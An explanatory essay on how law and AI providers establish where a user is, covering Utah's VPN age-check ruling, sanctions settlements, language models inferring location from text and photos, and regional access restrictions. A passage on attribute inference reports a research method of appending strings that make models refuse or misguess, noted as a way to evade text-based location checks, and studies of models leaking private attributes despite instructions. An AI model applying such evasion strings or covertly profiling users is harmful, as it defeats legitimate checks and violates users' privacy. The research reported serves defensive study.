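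That text uses the word "reasonable" about checking someone's age but not about establishing their location. According to FOX 13's *Federal judge sides with porn sites, blocks Utah's tough new age-verification law*, Barlow concluded that the amended law "essentially imposes strict liability" on such companies for determining where their users are, meaning that a company can be liable however careful it was. His interpretation leaves little room for the milder reading EFF had suggested, under which a site probably had to ask for proof of age only if it actually learned that a VPN user was in Utah.

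The state also proposed narrowing down a VPN user's location with signals such as time zone, language, currency and account history. According to Biometric Update's *Utah’s VPN age check provision blocked over strict geolocation standard*, Barlow gave the example of a user whose settings show an Indian time zone, Hindi and rupees, and who probably isn't in Utah. These signals are good at excluding people on other continents but poor at distinguishing users in Salt Lake City from those in Denver, which share a time zone, language and currency.

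Barlow found that the rule probably violates the dormant Commerce Clause, a constitutional doctrine that prevents states from excessively burdening interstate trade. He rejected Aylo's separate argument that the rule was invalid simply because it had effects outside Utah. A state may therefore still be able to regulate a foreign website's dealings with people within its borders, if the burden isn't excessive.

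In this preliminary ruling, Barlow judged what is likely to succeed, and he hasn't finally decided whether the rule is constitutional. By 12 October, he had put the lawsuit on hold because the legislature might change the law (Winslow, 2026, *Pornhub's lawsuit against Utah is on hold — for now*). Adding a requirement of reasonable effort would bring the law closer to what the attorney general says it already means.

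Other websites may not be safe in the meantime. Before the ruling, Utah had agreed not to enforce the rule against Aylo, but Cabrera (2026), in *Utah won’t enforce new VPN rules for Pornhub’s parent company*, reported that the exception was temporary and covered no one else. A 2025 Supreme Court decision also reduced federal judges' power to protect companies that didn't join a lawsuit. Aylo's suit doesn't challenge the ban on VPN instructions.

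Utah's mental-health chatbot law also depends on where the user actually is, so a similar complaint is conceivable, but the burden would be much lighter. Strict liability for location does the most harm when complying for every user is expensive. A chatbot company can tell all its American users that they are talking to an AI, and protect their data from advertisers, without asking anyone for identification. If it does, it matters little whether a user in Provo appears to be in Denver.

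### Reasonable steps: Australia

Australia's social media age limit only requires platforms to take reasonable steps, a qualification that Utah's rule lacks, so a child getting through does not in itself prove a violation. eSafety expects platforms to try to stop underage children from using VPNs to appear to be abroad. Children and parents face no penalty for evading the limit, so only platforms have a legal duty to respond.

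In practice, a VPN address should make a platform check the account for other signs of where the user lives and, if they suggest an Australian under 16, ask for an age check. This is much easier than what Utah requires, because years of account history can show where someone normally lives but not which state they are in today.

What counts as reasonable depends on the circumstances. The explanatory memorandum to the Australian legislation refers to the methods available, how well they work, what they cost and how they affect users' privacy. A small platform might satisfy a court with measures that would be inadequate for Instagram. A step that is too expensive now could become reasonable once vendors sell it cheaply.

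This flexibility leaves companies uncertain, because a platform can't know that its steps were reasonable until a regulator or court examines them, perhaps years later. Large fines also encourage it to collect more data than it needs. A platform should at least record which methods it considered, how often they failed and why it rejected the ones it didn't use. Otherwise it may struggle to explain why it let a particular VPN user through.

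Like the EU Court's test, the Australian standard tolerates some evasion and takes cost and privacy into account. But the Anne Frank website could treat every visitor as unknown and check each connection separately, whereas eSafety expects an Australian platform to use the information in its users' accounts. An AI company whose geoblock satisfies the European test might therefore still fail the Australian one.

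### Location data the company already holds

American sanctions cases concern a more basic failure, in which companies had location data and didn't check it. The US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which enforces economic sanctions, settled with BitGo in December 2020. BitGo, a Californian company that provides digital wallets for cryptocurrency, recorded customers' IP addresses when they logged in. It used these records for security but not to screen for sanctioned places. As a result, it processed 183 transactions for people who appeared to be in Crimea, Cuba, Iran, Sudan and Syria.

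At first, BitGo asked new customers only for a name and an email address. In 2018, it started asking which country they were in, but it generally didn't check their answers. BitGo paid $98,830 over transactions worth about $9,100 in total.

BitPay, which processes cryptocurrency payments for merchants, settled with OFAC in February 2021 for $507,375. It had checked that the merchants weren't in sanctioned places but hadn't screened their customers, even though it received information about them such as names, addresses and, from November 2017, IP addresses. Buyers in sanctioned places made 2,102 purchases worth about $129,000. An AI company that checks the businesses it sells to but ignores what it knows about their users could make the same mistake.

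OFAC can penalise a company under strict liability, even if it didn't know where its customers were, much as Utah's rule would allow. But in both cases OFAC emphasised that the company had reason to know. When setting a penalty, OFAC can also consider how careful the company was. Utah's Act gives no comparable guidance on location.

Neither settlement depended on VPN use. An Iranian customer who always connected through Germany would have appeared in BitGo's logs to be in Germany, and the settlement doesn't establish what BitGo should have done about him. OFAC's October 2021 guidance for the cryptocurrency industry went further. It suggested tools that compare IP addresses with known VPN addresses and detect improbable logins, such as one from the United States followed shortly by one from Japan.

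A duty limited to existing data intrudes relatively little on privacy, because the company needn't ask for anything new, but the company can reduce its duty by recording less. A chatbot provider that deletes IP addresses after an hour has little history to search, whether it does so to protect its users or to avoid learning that some of them are in Iran. OFAC's strict liability weakens the second motive, because the provider could still be penalised for serving users in Iran.

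### The same VPN user under each standard

Suppose an AI companion site that markets itself as pornographic has to check the age of every user in Utah. An adult in Salt Lake City doesn't want to upload his driving licence, so he sets his VPN to Denver. The company's database labels his IP address as a VPN, and his clock shows Mountain Time. Last Tuesday, with the VPN off, he logged in from a Salt Lake City IP address. The table shows how each standard would apply to this age-check rule, though the standards come from laws on different subjects.

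| Standard | What the company must do about him | If it still fails to check his age | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual location (Utah's S.B. 73, now blocked for Aylo) | Check his age, because he is in Utah | It is liable, even if it had no evidence of where he was | It may check everyone's age, wherever they are |
| Effective measures (*Anne Frank Fonds*) | Operate a state-of-the-art geoblock. Whether that includes acting on the VPN label is unsettled | It is probably not liable if the geoblock was good enough | Most people elsewhere can use the site freely, unless it blocks all VPNs |
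| Serious discouragement (*Google v CNIL*) | Make it hard enough to get round the check that most people won't try | It is probably not liable for one determined user | Few people elsewhere notice |
| Reasonable steps (Australia) | Treat the VPN label as a reason to look at his account, find Tuesday's login and ask for proof of age | It is liable if it ignored those signs, but not merely because he got through | Some VPN users elsewhere face an unnecessary check |
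| Data already held (the OFAC settlements) | Search its own records, find Tuesday's login and act on it | It risks a penalty, and ignoring the login makes its position worse | It collects little or no new data |

If he had never turned the VPN off, the company's records would show only that he was using a VPN and that his clock was set to Mountain Time, which Denver also uses. Those records would no longer place him in Utah, but the company would still have to check his age under the actual-location standard. Under a reasonable-steps standard, it would have to choose between asking for his phone's position and checking the age of every VPN user on Mountain Time.

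## Whether a language model can tell where its user is

A VPN hides where a connection comes from, but it doesn't change what the user types. The man in Salt Lake City who set his VPN to Denver might ask the companion site's chatbot for a bar near Temple Square, and the model could infer that he is in Utah. In tests, language models have often named the home city of someone who never stated it. It's much less clear that a provider could rely on such guesses to apply a law. The tests mostly measured how well models could infer where people live, rather than where they are at the time, and the people in them had written enough to reveal it.

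### What the model receives

A language model normally has no access to the user's IP address, phone location or billing record. It receives the conversation, the developer's instructions and whatever the provider adds. If none of this mentions a place, the model has only clues in the user's words.

In *I really don’t like ChatGPT’s new memory dossier*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) examined the notes that ChatGPT had compiled about him. One entry, reproduced in Schneier's *What LLMs Know About Their Users*, listed his location as the United States, without naming a state, and included a warning that a VPN could make this inaccurate.

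ChatGPT can also receive saved memories. Embrace The Red's *How ChatGPT Remembers You* shows one dated 4 May 2025 that reads "The user lives in Seattle." This is evidence of residence, whereas Willison's entry was an estimate of where he was at the time. If a Seattle resident goes on holiday to Mexico, the model could receive one entry that indicates the United States and another that indicates Mexico, and both could be correct.

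A provider may hold location data that it never passes to the model. Mireshghallah and Li (2025) point out in *Position* that Google's Gemini app collects location information from adults by default, but that doesn't show that the model receives a location with each question.

Developers who build apps on a model can supply a location when they turn on web search. OpenAI's reference documentation lists optional fields for the city, region, country and time zone, and describes the location as "always approximate". The documentation for Spring, a programming framework that connects to Anthropic's models, lists the same four fields in *Record Class AnthropicWebSearchTool.UserLocation* and says they are for localising search results.

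The region field can hold the word "Utah", so it's precise enough to identify a state whose law might apply. But the format has no place to record whether Utah is where the user is or where they live, how the developer found out, or when. Geofeeds omit much the same information. A developer who only wants to show nearby restaurants might fill in the region from an IP lookup, and the model might then rely on it to answer a question about tenancy law.

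### When the default is the United States

Leaving the field empty can be worse than having no field. In *Models are told the user is in the USA*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer asked GPT-5.5 what country he was in. The model answered that it didn't know when web search was off, but when web search was on but unused, it answered that he appeared to be in the United States.

The developer found that OpenAI's server had added a sentence to the prompt giving the United States as the user's estimated location. He could prevent this by sending a location field that contained the word "approximate" but no place. Someone replied on the forum that the behaviour was expected, and advised developers to set the location themselves because the decision whether to provide one is usually best made in the app. That is sensible advice for developers who know where their users are, but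 it didn't help this developer, who had complained because he didn't know.

The basic example in OpenAI's current guide, *Web search*, also omits the user's location. It uses the newer GPT-6 Astra, and the thread doesn't show whether the same default applies to that model. If it does, a developer who copies the example will unknowingly treat all users as being in the United States.

Suppose a tenant in Manchester mentions council tax while asking such an app how much notice her landlord has to give. The model might rely on the added sentence and answer under American law, or rely on the mention of council tax and answer under English law. The forum thread demonstrates a default country, which isn't the same as a default law. To test for a default law, a researcher could ask a model the same legal questions with no location, with an American one and with a British one, and count how often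 the answers given without a location relied on American law without acknowledging the assumption.

### Locating people from what they write

Much of the research on this kind of inference builds on *Beyond Memorization*, for which Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) collected 5,814 comments that 520 Reddit users had posted between 2012 and early 2016. They gave the comments to nine models and asked for three ranked guesses about each of eight attributes, including the user's location, age and income.

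Reddit doesn't publish where its users live, so the researchers established the answers themselves by reading every profile, labelling the attributes they could work out, and rating how certain they were. Unlike the models, they could see which forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the harder cases.

In one of their examples, a user who hasn't named a place complains about an intersection on the way to work and about getting stuck there "waiting for a hook turn". A hook turn is a right turn made from the left-hand lane, and it's closely associated with Melbourne. GPT-4 named Melbourne and gave the hook turn as its reason.

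GPT-4 was the most accurate of the nine. Across all eight attributes, its first guess matched the researchers' label 85.5% of the time, and at least one of its three guesses matched 95.2% of the time. The researchers also tested it with less revealing material:

| What GPT-4 received | How often the first guess was right |
|---|---|
| A Reddit user's comments | 86.2% for location |
| The same comments after software had removed places, names, dates and similar details | About 55% for location |
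| A simulated conversation in which a chatbot tried to find out where the user lived | 60.3% for location |
| One synthetic reply to one question | 73.7% for all eight attributes together |

The second result is the most striking because the software had removed every place name it could detect. The remaining dialect and references to local habits were often enough to infer the location. In the simulated conversations, GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the user. The chatbot had a hidden instruction to discover the user's home, age and sex, and the user had an instruction not to reveal them. An ordinary chatbot that isn't trying to locate its user would presumably learn less.

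The researchers used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and today's leading models probably do at least as well on the same comments. Later experiments aren't directly comparable. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy of around 50% on open-source models, but for several attributes together and on different texts. The developer in the forum thread wrote that OpenAI's models did "quite badly" on his own unpublished tests of inferring a user's location, and he blamed the American default.

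Yan and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent the inference. Their method rewrites the most revealing words and adds a short string of text that makes the model refuse to guess, which cut accuracy to below 5%. For models that guess anyway, they developed a string that steers the model towards a wrong answer. A user could in principle do the same to avoid a text-based location check. This would take more skill than turning on a VPN, because finding a suitable string requires access to the probabilities inside a model. However, a string that works on one text often works on others.

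### Locating photographs

Users also send chatbots pictures. Mireshghallah and Li note that in April 2025 people began using OpenAI's o3 model to find out where photographs were taken.

*Where on Earth?* (2025) tested 13 models on 810 images, with web search available. The models had to choose the right country from a list for 500 of the images and work out the location at street level for the other 310. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average accuracy of 56.32%. The best open-weight model, GLM-4.5V, reached 34.71%. The average combines a fairly easy task with a very hard one, so it doesn't show how often a model got the country right. Stronger models have also come out since.

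*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) tested GeoCLIP, a specialised model that estimates where a photograph was taken and can't hold a conversation. GeoCLIP came within 25 km of the true location for 36.57% of the images, within 200 km for 90.16% and within 750 km for 98.50%. The paper calls the last figure country-level accuracy, but a guess within 750 km can still be in the wrong country. Even a guess within 200 km can point to the wrong law. Brussels is within 200 km of Amsterdam, but the copyright in Anne Frank's manuscripts has expired in Belgium and not in the Netherlands. Las Vegas is within 200 km of St George, Utah, which is under a different state's law.

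Even if a model correctly identifies where a photograph was taken, the user may be somewhere else. They may have taken it years ago or copied it from a website, so a picture of a Dutch canal isn't evidence that the user is in the Netherlands.

The camera's position also wouldn't show where the person in the picture lives, which is what counts under the Amsterdam order against xAI. If a woman who lives in Utrecht posed in front of the Colosseum, GeoCLIP could place the photograph in Rome, but the order would still protect her. Users can also tamper with photographs. *Hiding in Plain Sight* proposes altering them so that a model places them in a distant location.

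### What the accuracy figures leave out

The 86.2% figure covers only the people whom the researchers could locate. They found locations for 251 of the 520 profiles and were reasonably certain of 232. GPT-4 therefore gave the right location for about 200 people, or 38% of the total. For more than half of the profiles, the researchers had no reliable answer to compare with its guess. A provider would have to decide about all its users, including those whose messages reveal little about where they are.

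These people also revealed an unusual amount about themselves. Staab and colleagues chose 381 Reddit forums where they expected people to share personal details, and the profiles averaged about eleven comments each. Many chats, by contrast, contain only a question or two. In its notes on Willison, ChatGPT listed his average "conversation depth" as 2.5, which presumably means two or three exchanges.

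The figure understates what a model can do in one respect. The researchers didn't count "Ohio" as fully correct when the label was Cleveland, Ohio, even though knowing the state is enough to tell which state's law applies.

A bigger difficulty is that these experiments are better evidence about where a user lives than about where the user is at the time. The researchers told their chatbot to find the user's "place of living", and most of the clues in their examples, such as a commute or a local bus fare, also concern residence. Even for residence, the clues can be old. In one synthetic example, a man describes his baptism and how his mother pushed him around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum. The expected answer is Athens. Apart from the word "here", nothing in the comment shows that he still lives there.

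Dialect is also weak evidence of where a user is. A complaint in Singaporean English about who should get a seat, for example, might come from someone in Singapore or from a Singaporean student in Utah writing about a trip home. The subject of a question is even weaker evidence. Someone who asks about Texas probate law may live in Ohio and be sorting out her aunt's house in Houston.

Three guesses are less useful to a provider than to a researcher. If a model answers Denver, Boise and Salt Lake City for a user in Salt Lake City, it passes a top-3 test, but the provider still has three states' laws to choose from.

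Another problem is that a model can be right about nearly all users and still be wrong about most of those it places somewhere with few users. About 1% of Americans live in Utah. Suppose a model correctly flags 90% of the users who are there and wrongly flags 1% of the users who aren't. Out of 100,000 American users, about 1,000 are in Utah, and the model flags 900 of them. It also flags 990 people in other states, so more than half of the users the provider then treats as being in Utah are somewhere else.

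If the rule only adds a disclosure, those 990 people lose nothing. If it requires proof of age, they all have to upload a licence, even though their own state's law may not require it. A user who wants to avoid the rule can say he's in Denver.

### Whether to trust a model's confidence

A provider could handle wrong guesses more easily if the model were well calibrated, meaning that guesses assigned 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The provider could then act on the confident guesses and look for other evidence when confidence is low.

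*Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) comes close to measuring this. Its system used GPT-4 to infer attributes of Reddit users and gave each inference one of five confidence scores. From the lowest score to the highest, accuracy was 85%, 88%, 93%, 100% and 100%.

The ranking is encouraging, but the scores aren't probabilities. Answers with the lowest score were still correct 85% of the time, so a provider that read that score as "probably wrong" would throw away good evidence. The figures also combine all the attributes, which would hide a case where a model is reliable about a user's occupation but overconfident about his state.

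Figures for ordinary chats are hard to produce. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond PII* that existing collections of conversations with language models don't include verified facts about the users. A researcher can ask a model where a user was, but can't check the answer. The synthetic replies in the study by Staab and colleagues are a partial substitute, since each is a single reply to one question. But the researchers kept only the replies that contained the attribute they were looking for, so the 73.7% doesn't apply to a message someone happened to send.

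An AI company could run a better test with its own data. It could have the model guess the locations of users who have agreed to share their phone's position, without showing the model that position, and then check the guesses. It would need to report results separately for each state and for short conversations, and compare them with a simple rule such as guessing the most common state for everyone. The results might not hold for users who don't share their position, since they may write differently, and those are the users the company needs the model for.

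### One conversation, cue by cue

Suppose that one night in July a woman writes to a chatbot that its maker sells as help with anxiety. She says it's ten past two and she can't sleep because her landlord in Austin is keeping her whole deposit over the colour she painted the hallway. She asks whether he can do that under Texas law, and says her old landlord in Leeds was never like this. After the chatbot replies, she thanks it and adds that she is staying at her sister's in Provo until Sunday, so she'll write to the landlord from there. The company's server logs her first message at 08:10 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

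| Cue | Where she is now | Where she lives |
|---|---|---|
| Ten past two, at 08:10 UTC | Fits Utah, Colorado and Mexico City, but not Austin, where it's ten past three | Nothing |
| The spelling "colour" | Nothing | Very little. She probably learned to write outside the United States |
| A landlord in Austin | Slight evidence for Austin | Moderate evidence for Austin, though people often argue about a deposit after moving out |
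| The question about Texas law | Nothing | Nothing beyond what the landlord already shows |
| An old landlord in Leeds | Nothing | She used to live in England |
| Staying at her sister's in Provo until Sunday | Strong evidence for Utah, until Sunday | Evidence against Utah, since she's a guest |

After the first message, a model that had to name one location would probably choose Austin. That would count as correct in a test like the one on Reddit comments, but it would be wrong for Utah's chatbot law, which protects her while she is in Provo. The only cue that might have corrected the model is the time, which it could use only if it also had the server's clock.

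Her second message is as good evidence of where she is as a conversation can provide. She has no obvious reason to lie, and she volunteered the information for a different purpose. The company should treat her as a Utah user. It should be more cautious about assuming where she lives, because the deposit dispute suggests that she may have just left the flat.

The flat is in Austin, so Texas law almost certainly governs the deposit, whether she writes from Provo or Leeds. The model can therefore answer her question without her location. If it switched to Utah's tenancy rules because of the word "Provo", its answer would be worse, even though the evidence of her location was accurate.

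If ChatGPT or a similar service saved a memory from this conversation, "The user is in Provo" would go out of date on Sunday, and "The user rents in Austin" may already be out of date. A memory with the date and her own words, such as "staying in Provo until Sunday", would at least indicate when a later model should stop relying on it.

### The case against inferring location unasked

A user who denies a chatbot access to her phone's location may reasonably believe that she has kept her location private, but her refusal achieves very little if the company works it out from her messages.

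Most people can't hide personal attributes from a language model by writing carefully. Wang and colleagues showed 240 people in the United States short texts and asked which personal attributes a language model could infer from them. The participants' answers were only a little better than chance. When they rewrote the texts to prevent the inference, they succeeded in 28% of cases. They most often paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. Making the text vaguer worked better. Language models also rarely refused to make such inferences in tests that Staab and colleagues ran in 2023. Google's PaLM 2 models refused most often, at 10.7% of requests.

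People don't always mind the inferences themselves. For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a model could infer from their chat histories. Across 215 inferences, the participants were more often curious than distressed. They were uncomfortable mainly when an inference misrepresented them or someone might use it in a way they didn't expect. They were much less comfortable with advertisers and outside apps having the inferences than with the company that runs the chatbot having them.

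The group was small, and the researchers asked about better conversations, advertising and actions by other companies' apps, not about legal rules. Still, a user who loses a feature because of her spelling could complain both that the inference may be wrong and that she didn't expect the company to use her spelling that way. Dialect and language also reveal where people come from, so a provider that relies on them to locate users would make more mistakes about immigrants and travellers than about people who have never moved.

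A model that has a user's location may reveal it to others. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models similarly reveal a user's health, religion or financial trouble. It gave five current models a fictional user's memories, including records that pointed to one sensitive attribute, and asked them to reply to routine messages about hotels, meals and travel. A second model then read each reply and tried to guess the attribute. The benchmark contains 950 such cases.

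When instructed to protect the user's privacy, GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash named the attribute outright in fewer than 1% of cases. But a separate model that read the replies could still infer it within three guesses in 25.2%, 16.2% and 16.3% of cases respectively, usually because the first model had asked for something revealing, such as a fridge for medication. A case counted as a leak if any of five sampled replies gave the attribute away, and the researchers subtracted the cases in which the guessing model would have got it right without the sensitive records.

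Huang and colleagues didn't test location, but it could leak in the same way. An assistant with "Provo" in its context might offer a colleague a call at nine o'clock Mountain Time. If the woman hadn't told her employer that she was away, the assistant would have revealed it without naming a town.

### When her rights depend on it

The best reply to these objections is that the user's legal position may depend on where she is or lives. If a model ignores every sign of the user's location, it can't tell the tenant in Manchester which country's notice period applies to her. A company that never considers whether someone is in Utah may fail to give her protections the state intended for her, unless it gives them to everybody.

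This reply works well for places the user has mentioned. Monteiro and colleagues distinguish between a fact someone states and a conclusion a model draws from it. When the woman wrote that her landlord was in Austin, she wanted the chatbot to take that into account, and it would be absurd to make her repeat it in a form, but she didn't invite the chatbot to draw conclusions from her spelling.

Inferring a user's location from her messages works less well when the company would use the inference against her. Short messages are poor evidence of location, she can't easily check the result, and asking her is usually easier and more accurate. A company that wants to refuse a service based on an inferred location should first have to show how often it would refuse the wrong people.

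If the GDPR covers the user, the company needs a legal ground for working out her location. One ground is that a legal obligation requires the processing, but the obligation has to come from EU law or a member state's law. A company that analysed the Munich woman's messages to find out whether Utah law protected her couldn't use that ground, and would probably have to argue that it had a legitimate interest.

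It could strengthen that argument by not giving its advertising department the sentence that revealed the town, and by recording only whether she was in Utah, much as the Portability Regulation requires film services to do.

American sanctions law could push companies the other way. OFAC penalised BitGo for ignoring IP addresses in its own records. If a chatbot user mentions that he is writing from Tehran, the company has that in its records too. Neither of the two OFAC settlements dealt with the text of conversations, so they don't establish whether a company has to search it. If regulators decided that companies must search conversations, a company would have a strong reason to scan every user's chats for signs of a sanctioned country.

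## Finding the user behind a cloud reseller or an app

When someone uses a model through another company's app, the text of their messages may be the model developer's only evidence of where they are. Developers handle this mainly through contracts that make each business customer responsible for its own users. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, also excludes some companies because of who owns them, wherever they operate.

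### One request from Kherson

Suppose a pharmacist in Kherson, in southern Ukraine, uses an app on her phone to translate a German leaflet. A company in Warsaw makes the app and runs it on a rented server in Frankfurt. The app uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, where Amazon's cloud business, AWS, offers models from several developers.

Her phone connects to the Frankfurt server, so the app maker sees her IP address. The server then sends Bedrock a new request containing the leaflet and an instruction to translate it. AWS sees a connection from Frankfurt, so even a perfect IP lookup would return Germany.

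Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, AWS hosts and manages Bedrock. The connection therefore ends at Amazon's machines, and Anthropic learns only what AWS passes on.

| Company | Location evidence it can have | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| App maker | Her IP address, phone settings, app-store country and payment record, and her phone's position if she shares it | Her real location, if she uses a VPN and shares nothing else |
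| AWS | The Frankfurt server's address, the app maker's billing details and any clues in the text | Her address, device and account |
| Anthropic | The app maker's identity and whatever AWS passes on | Her address, device and account, and possibly the text |

If the app maker used Anthropic's own interface instead of Bedrock, Anthropic would see the text and the Frankfurt address, but not the pharmacist's connection. It would see her connection only if she used Claude's app or website. If she paid for a subscription there, Anthropic would also have her card details, and it tells customers that a card's billing address must match the card's country of origin.

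The app maker could pass her location along, for example in the optional field for web search. But it has little reason to do so for a translation, and sending her location to two more companies would intrude on her privacy.

### Where the model runs

The place where a data centre processes a request does not show where the user is. AWS's *Regional availability by models* describes three settings that an app maker can choose from. Requests can stay in one AWS Region (a particular group of data centres), move among Regions within a wider area such as the EU, or go to any supported Region in the world. A customer in Sydney can also choose between two overlapping areas, one limited to Australia and the other covering Asia Pacific.

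With the worldwide setting, requests go wherever there is spare capacity, as Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* explains. A data centre in Ohio may translate the leaflet just because it was less busy. If the Warsaw company has chosen to keep its data in Frankfurt, all its users' requests go there, whether the users live in Kherson or Kraków.

The processing region can matter under laws on where companies may store or send data, but it's easy to confuse with the regions where a developer permits its models to be used. In Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)*, the statement that availability "varies by region" refers to AWS Regions. Anthropic's Supported Regions Policy instead lists the countries and territories whose people and companies may use Claude. A request can therefore reach a model in AWS's Frankfurt Region even though the person who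 sent it isn't permitted to use that model.

### Who is on the list

The pharmacist is one of those people. Anthropic supports Ukraine except for Crimea and the Donetsk, Luhansk, Zaporizhzhia and Kherson provinces, according to *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*, a report on the Ukrainian news site izvestia.kiev.ua. Russia occupies parts of these provinces, but Ukraine controls the cities of Kherson and Zaporizhzhia. People in both cities have still lost access to Claude because the list follows provincial boundaries. The exclusion also covers companies registered in these provinces, even if their staff now work elsewhere in Ukraine or abroad.

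Poor geolocation does not cause this mistake. A service would block the whole city if its database placed every phone in Kherson correctly, and would let a few people through if the database wrongly placed some of those phones in Odesa.

OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* is a similar list, which omits China, Cuba and Belarus. OpenAI warns that "accessing or offering access" outside the listed places may lead it to block or suspend an account. Because the warning includes "offering" access, it covers app makers as well as users.

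Anthropic's list restricts access partly by where the user is. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) describes three excluded groups: people physically in an unsupported region, companies registered in one and their employees, and companies in which people or organisations from such a region have a controlling stake. A German engineer therefore can't use Claude during a week in Shanghai but can once he is home.

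### How contracts pass the duty down

Of the three companies in the chain, the Warsaw app maker is best placed to notice that the pharmacist is in Kherson, and Anthropic's contract makes the app maker responsible for her use. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, a business customer "and its Users" may use the service only in compliance with the Supported Regions Policy. The pharmacist never agreed to those terms, so the app maker has to apply Anthropic's list of supported countries to her through its own terms. Knack (2026), which makes software for building business apps, includes the list among the developers' policies in its terms.

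The terms don't specify how to check where users are. If Anthropic reasonably believes that even one user is breaking the policy, it can suspend all or part of the customer's access. This gives the app maker a reason to check, but a weak one if Anthropic can see only a server in Frankfurt.

Other clauses focus on the customer rather than its users. The customer must help Anthropic verify the customer's own identity and its use of the service, but the clause doesn't mention the identities of the app's users. The customer must also defend Anthropic against certain legal claims, including those over breaches of the usage policy and the ban on unapproved resale, but the clause doesn't mention breaches of the regional policy.

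Buying the same model through a cloud platform affects the evidence about the user more than it affects the rule. The Bedrock terms from Anthropic (2024) were an agreement between Anthropic and the cloud customer, even though AWS receives the requests. Anthropic (2024) linked its terms for Vertex AI, Google's equivalent service, to the same country list. Both documents are old, but *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России*, a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, describes the policy in force since 12 November 2026 as also covering cloud platforms and resellers.

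### Providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role, regardless of contract terms. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for non-private purposes. People in the industry often use "deployer" for a company that builds a product on someone else's model, but under the Act that company is usually a provider.

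If the pharmacist worked in Gdańsk, Anthropic would be the provider of the model, the Warsaw company the provider of the translation app, and the pharmacy that employed her a deployer. AWS is harder to classify because the Act defines a distributor as someone in the supply chain who makes an AI *system* available, and Bedrock mainly offers models.

Anthropic has to give the app maker technical documentation about the model. If users chat with the app, its maker has to make sure they know they are dealing with an AI. Neither company has to locate the pharmacist to do either.

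A developer's list of supported countries can change who counts as a model's provider. Suppose a developer clearly bars distribution and use of its model in the EU, but an app maker builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, the app maker then counts as the provider. It would have to document how the developer trained the model, which it may be unable to do.

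### Why Anthropic added an ownership test

Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) describes companies from China and other unsupported countries using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Better location data couldn't have solved this problem, because a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore may have a real Singaporean office, bank account and IP address. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea* notes that the Financial Times had pointed to a growing number of such subsidiaries in Singapore.

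Anthropic was concerned about who controlled these companies. It argued that Chinese law can compel them to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff would prefer. It also feared that they would use Claude's answers to train competing models, which is known as distillation. So on 4 September 2025 it excluded organisations controlled through ownership from unsupported regions. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions.

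RTÉ's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* reports that Nicholas Cook, a lawyer who has worked for international firms in China, told AFP that no major American AI company had announced a formal ban of this kind before. He thought the immediate commercial effect might be modest, because many of the affected companies were already choosing Chinese models. An Anthropic executive put the effect on revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said he wasn't familiar with the case, but that China opposes politicising technology and trade.

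The rule also affects companies that few customers would think of as Chinese, such as Volvo Cars, which is based in Gothenburg but majority-owned by Geely, a group headquartered in Hangzhou. As the announcement is worded, a Swedish engineer couldn't use Claude for her work at Volvo Cars, but a Chinese citizen working for Ericsson in Stockholm could. That follows from Anthropic's reasoning about control, but the argument is stronger for a subsidiary that takes daily instructions from Beijing than for a carmaker with its own management and Swedish data-protection duties.

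### Counting to 50%

Indirect ownership can be calculated in more than one way, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't specify a method. Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60% of a holding company in Luxembourg, which owns 60% of a software firm in Singapore. Multiplying the shares gives the Shenzhen company 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the firm, which is below the threshold. Another method counts the holding company's full 60% stake as the Shenzhen company's, because the Shenzhen company controls the holding company, and this puts the firm over the threshold.

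OFAC, the American sanctions office, uses the second method when it works out whether sanctioned people own a company. Anthropic would probably reach the same result, because its rule covers control as well as ownership. OFAC's test starts at exactly 50% ownership, while Anthropic's numerical test requires more than 50%, so Anthropic would have to ask who controls a joint venture that is half-owned by a Chinese company.

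Evidence of who owns a customer comes from share registers, group accounts that list subsidiaries, and the customer's own declarations. Public ownership records are incomplete. EU countries keep registers of the people who ultimately own companies, but in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the rule that opened them to everyone. In 2025 the US Treasury exempted American companies from reporting their owners to it. Even an open register can be wrong if a nominee holds the shares for somebody else.

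Ownership can also change without affecting anything the developer sees. If the Singaporean firm's founders sell 55% of it to a Shenzhen company, its requests will look the same afterward. A developer that checks ownership only when a customer signs up will miss the sale.

It is also unclear how the policy treats individual owners. The 50% test in the 2025 announcement covered ownership by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, but press summaries of the current policy also mention people. Meduza's summary refers to companies controlled by people "from" those regions, whereas EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) refers to people "there". A German software company owned by a Russian who moved to Berlin in 2022 would be excluded under the first description but probably not under the second.

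Meduza found the May and November versions of the list of supported regions identical, although many Russian outlets reported a new ban in November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) likewise describes most of its changes as clarifications of existing rules.

### What a passport proves

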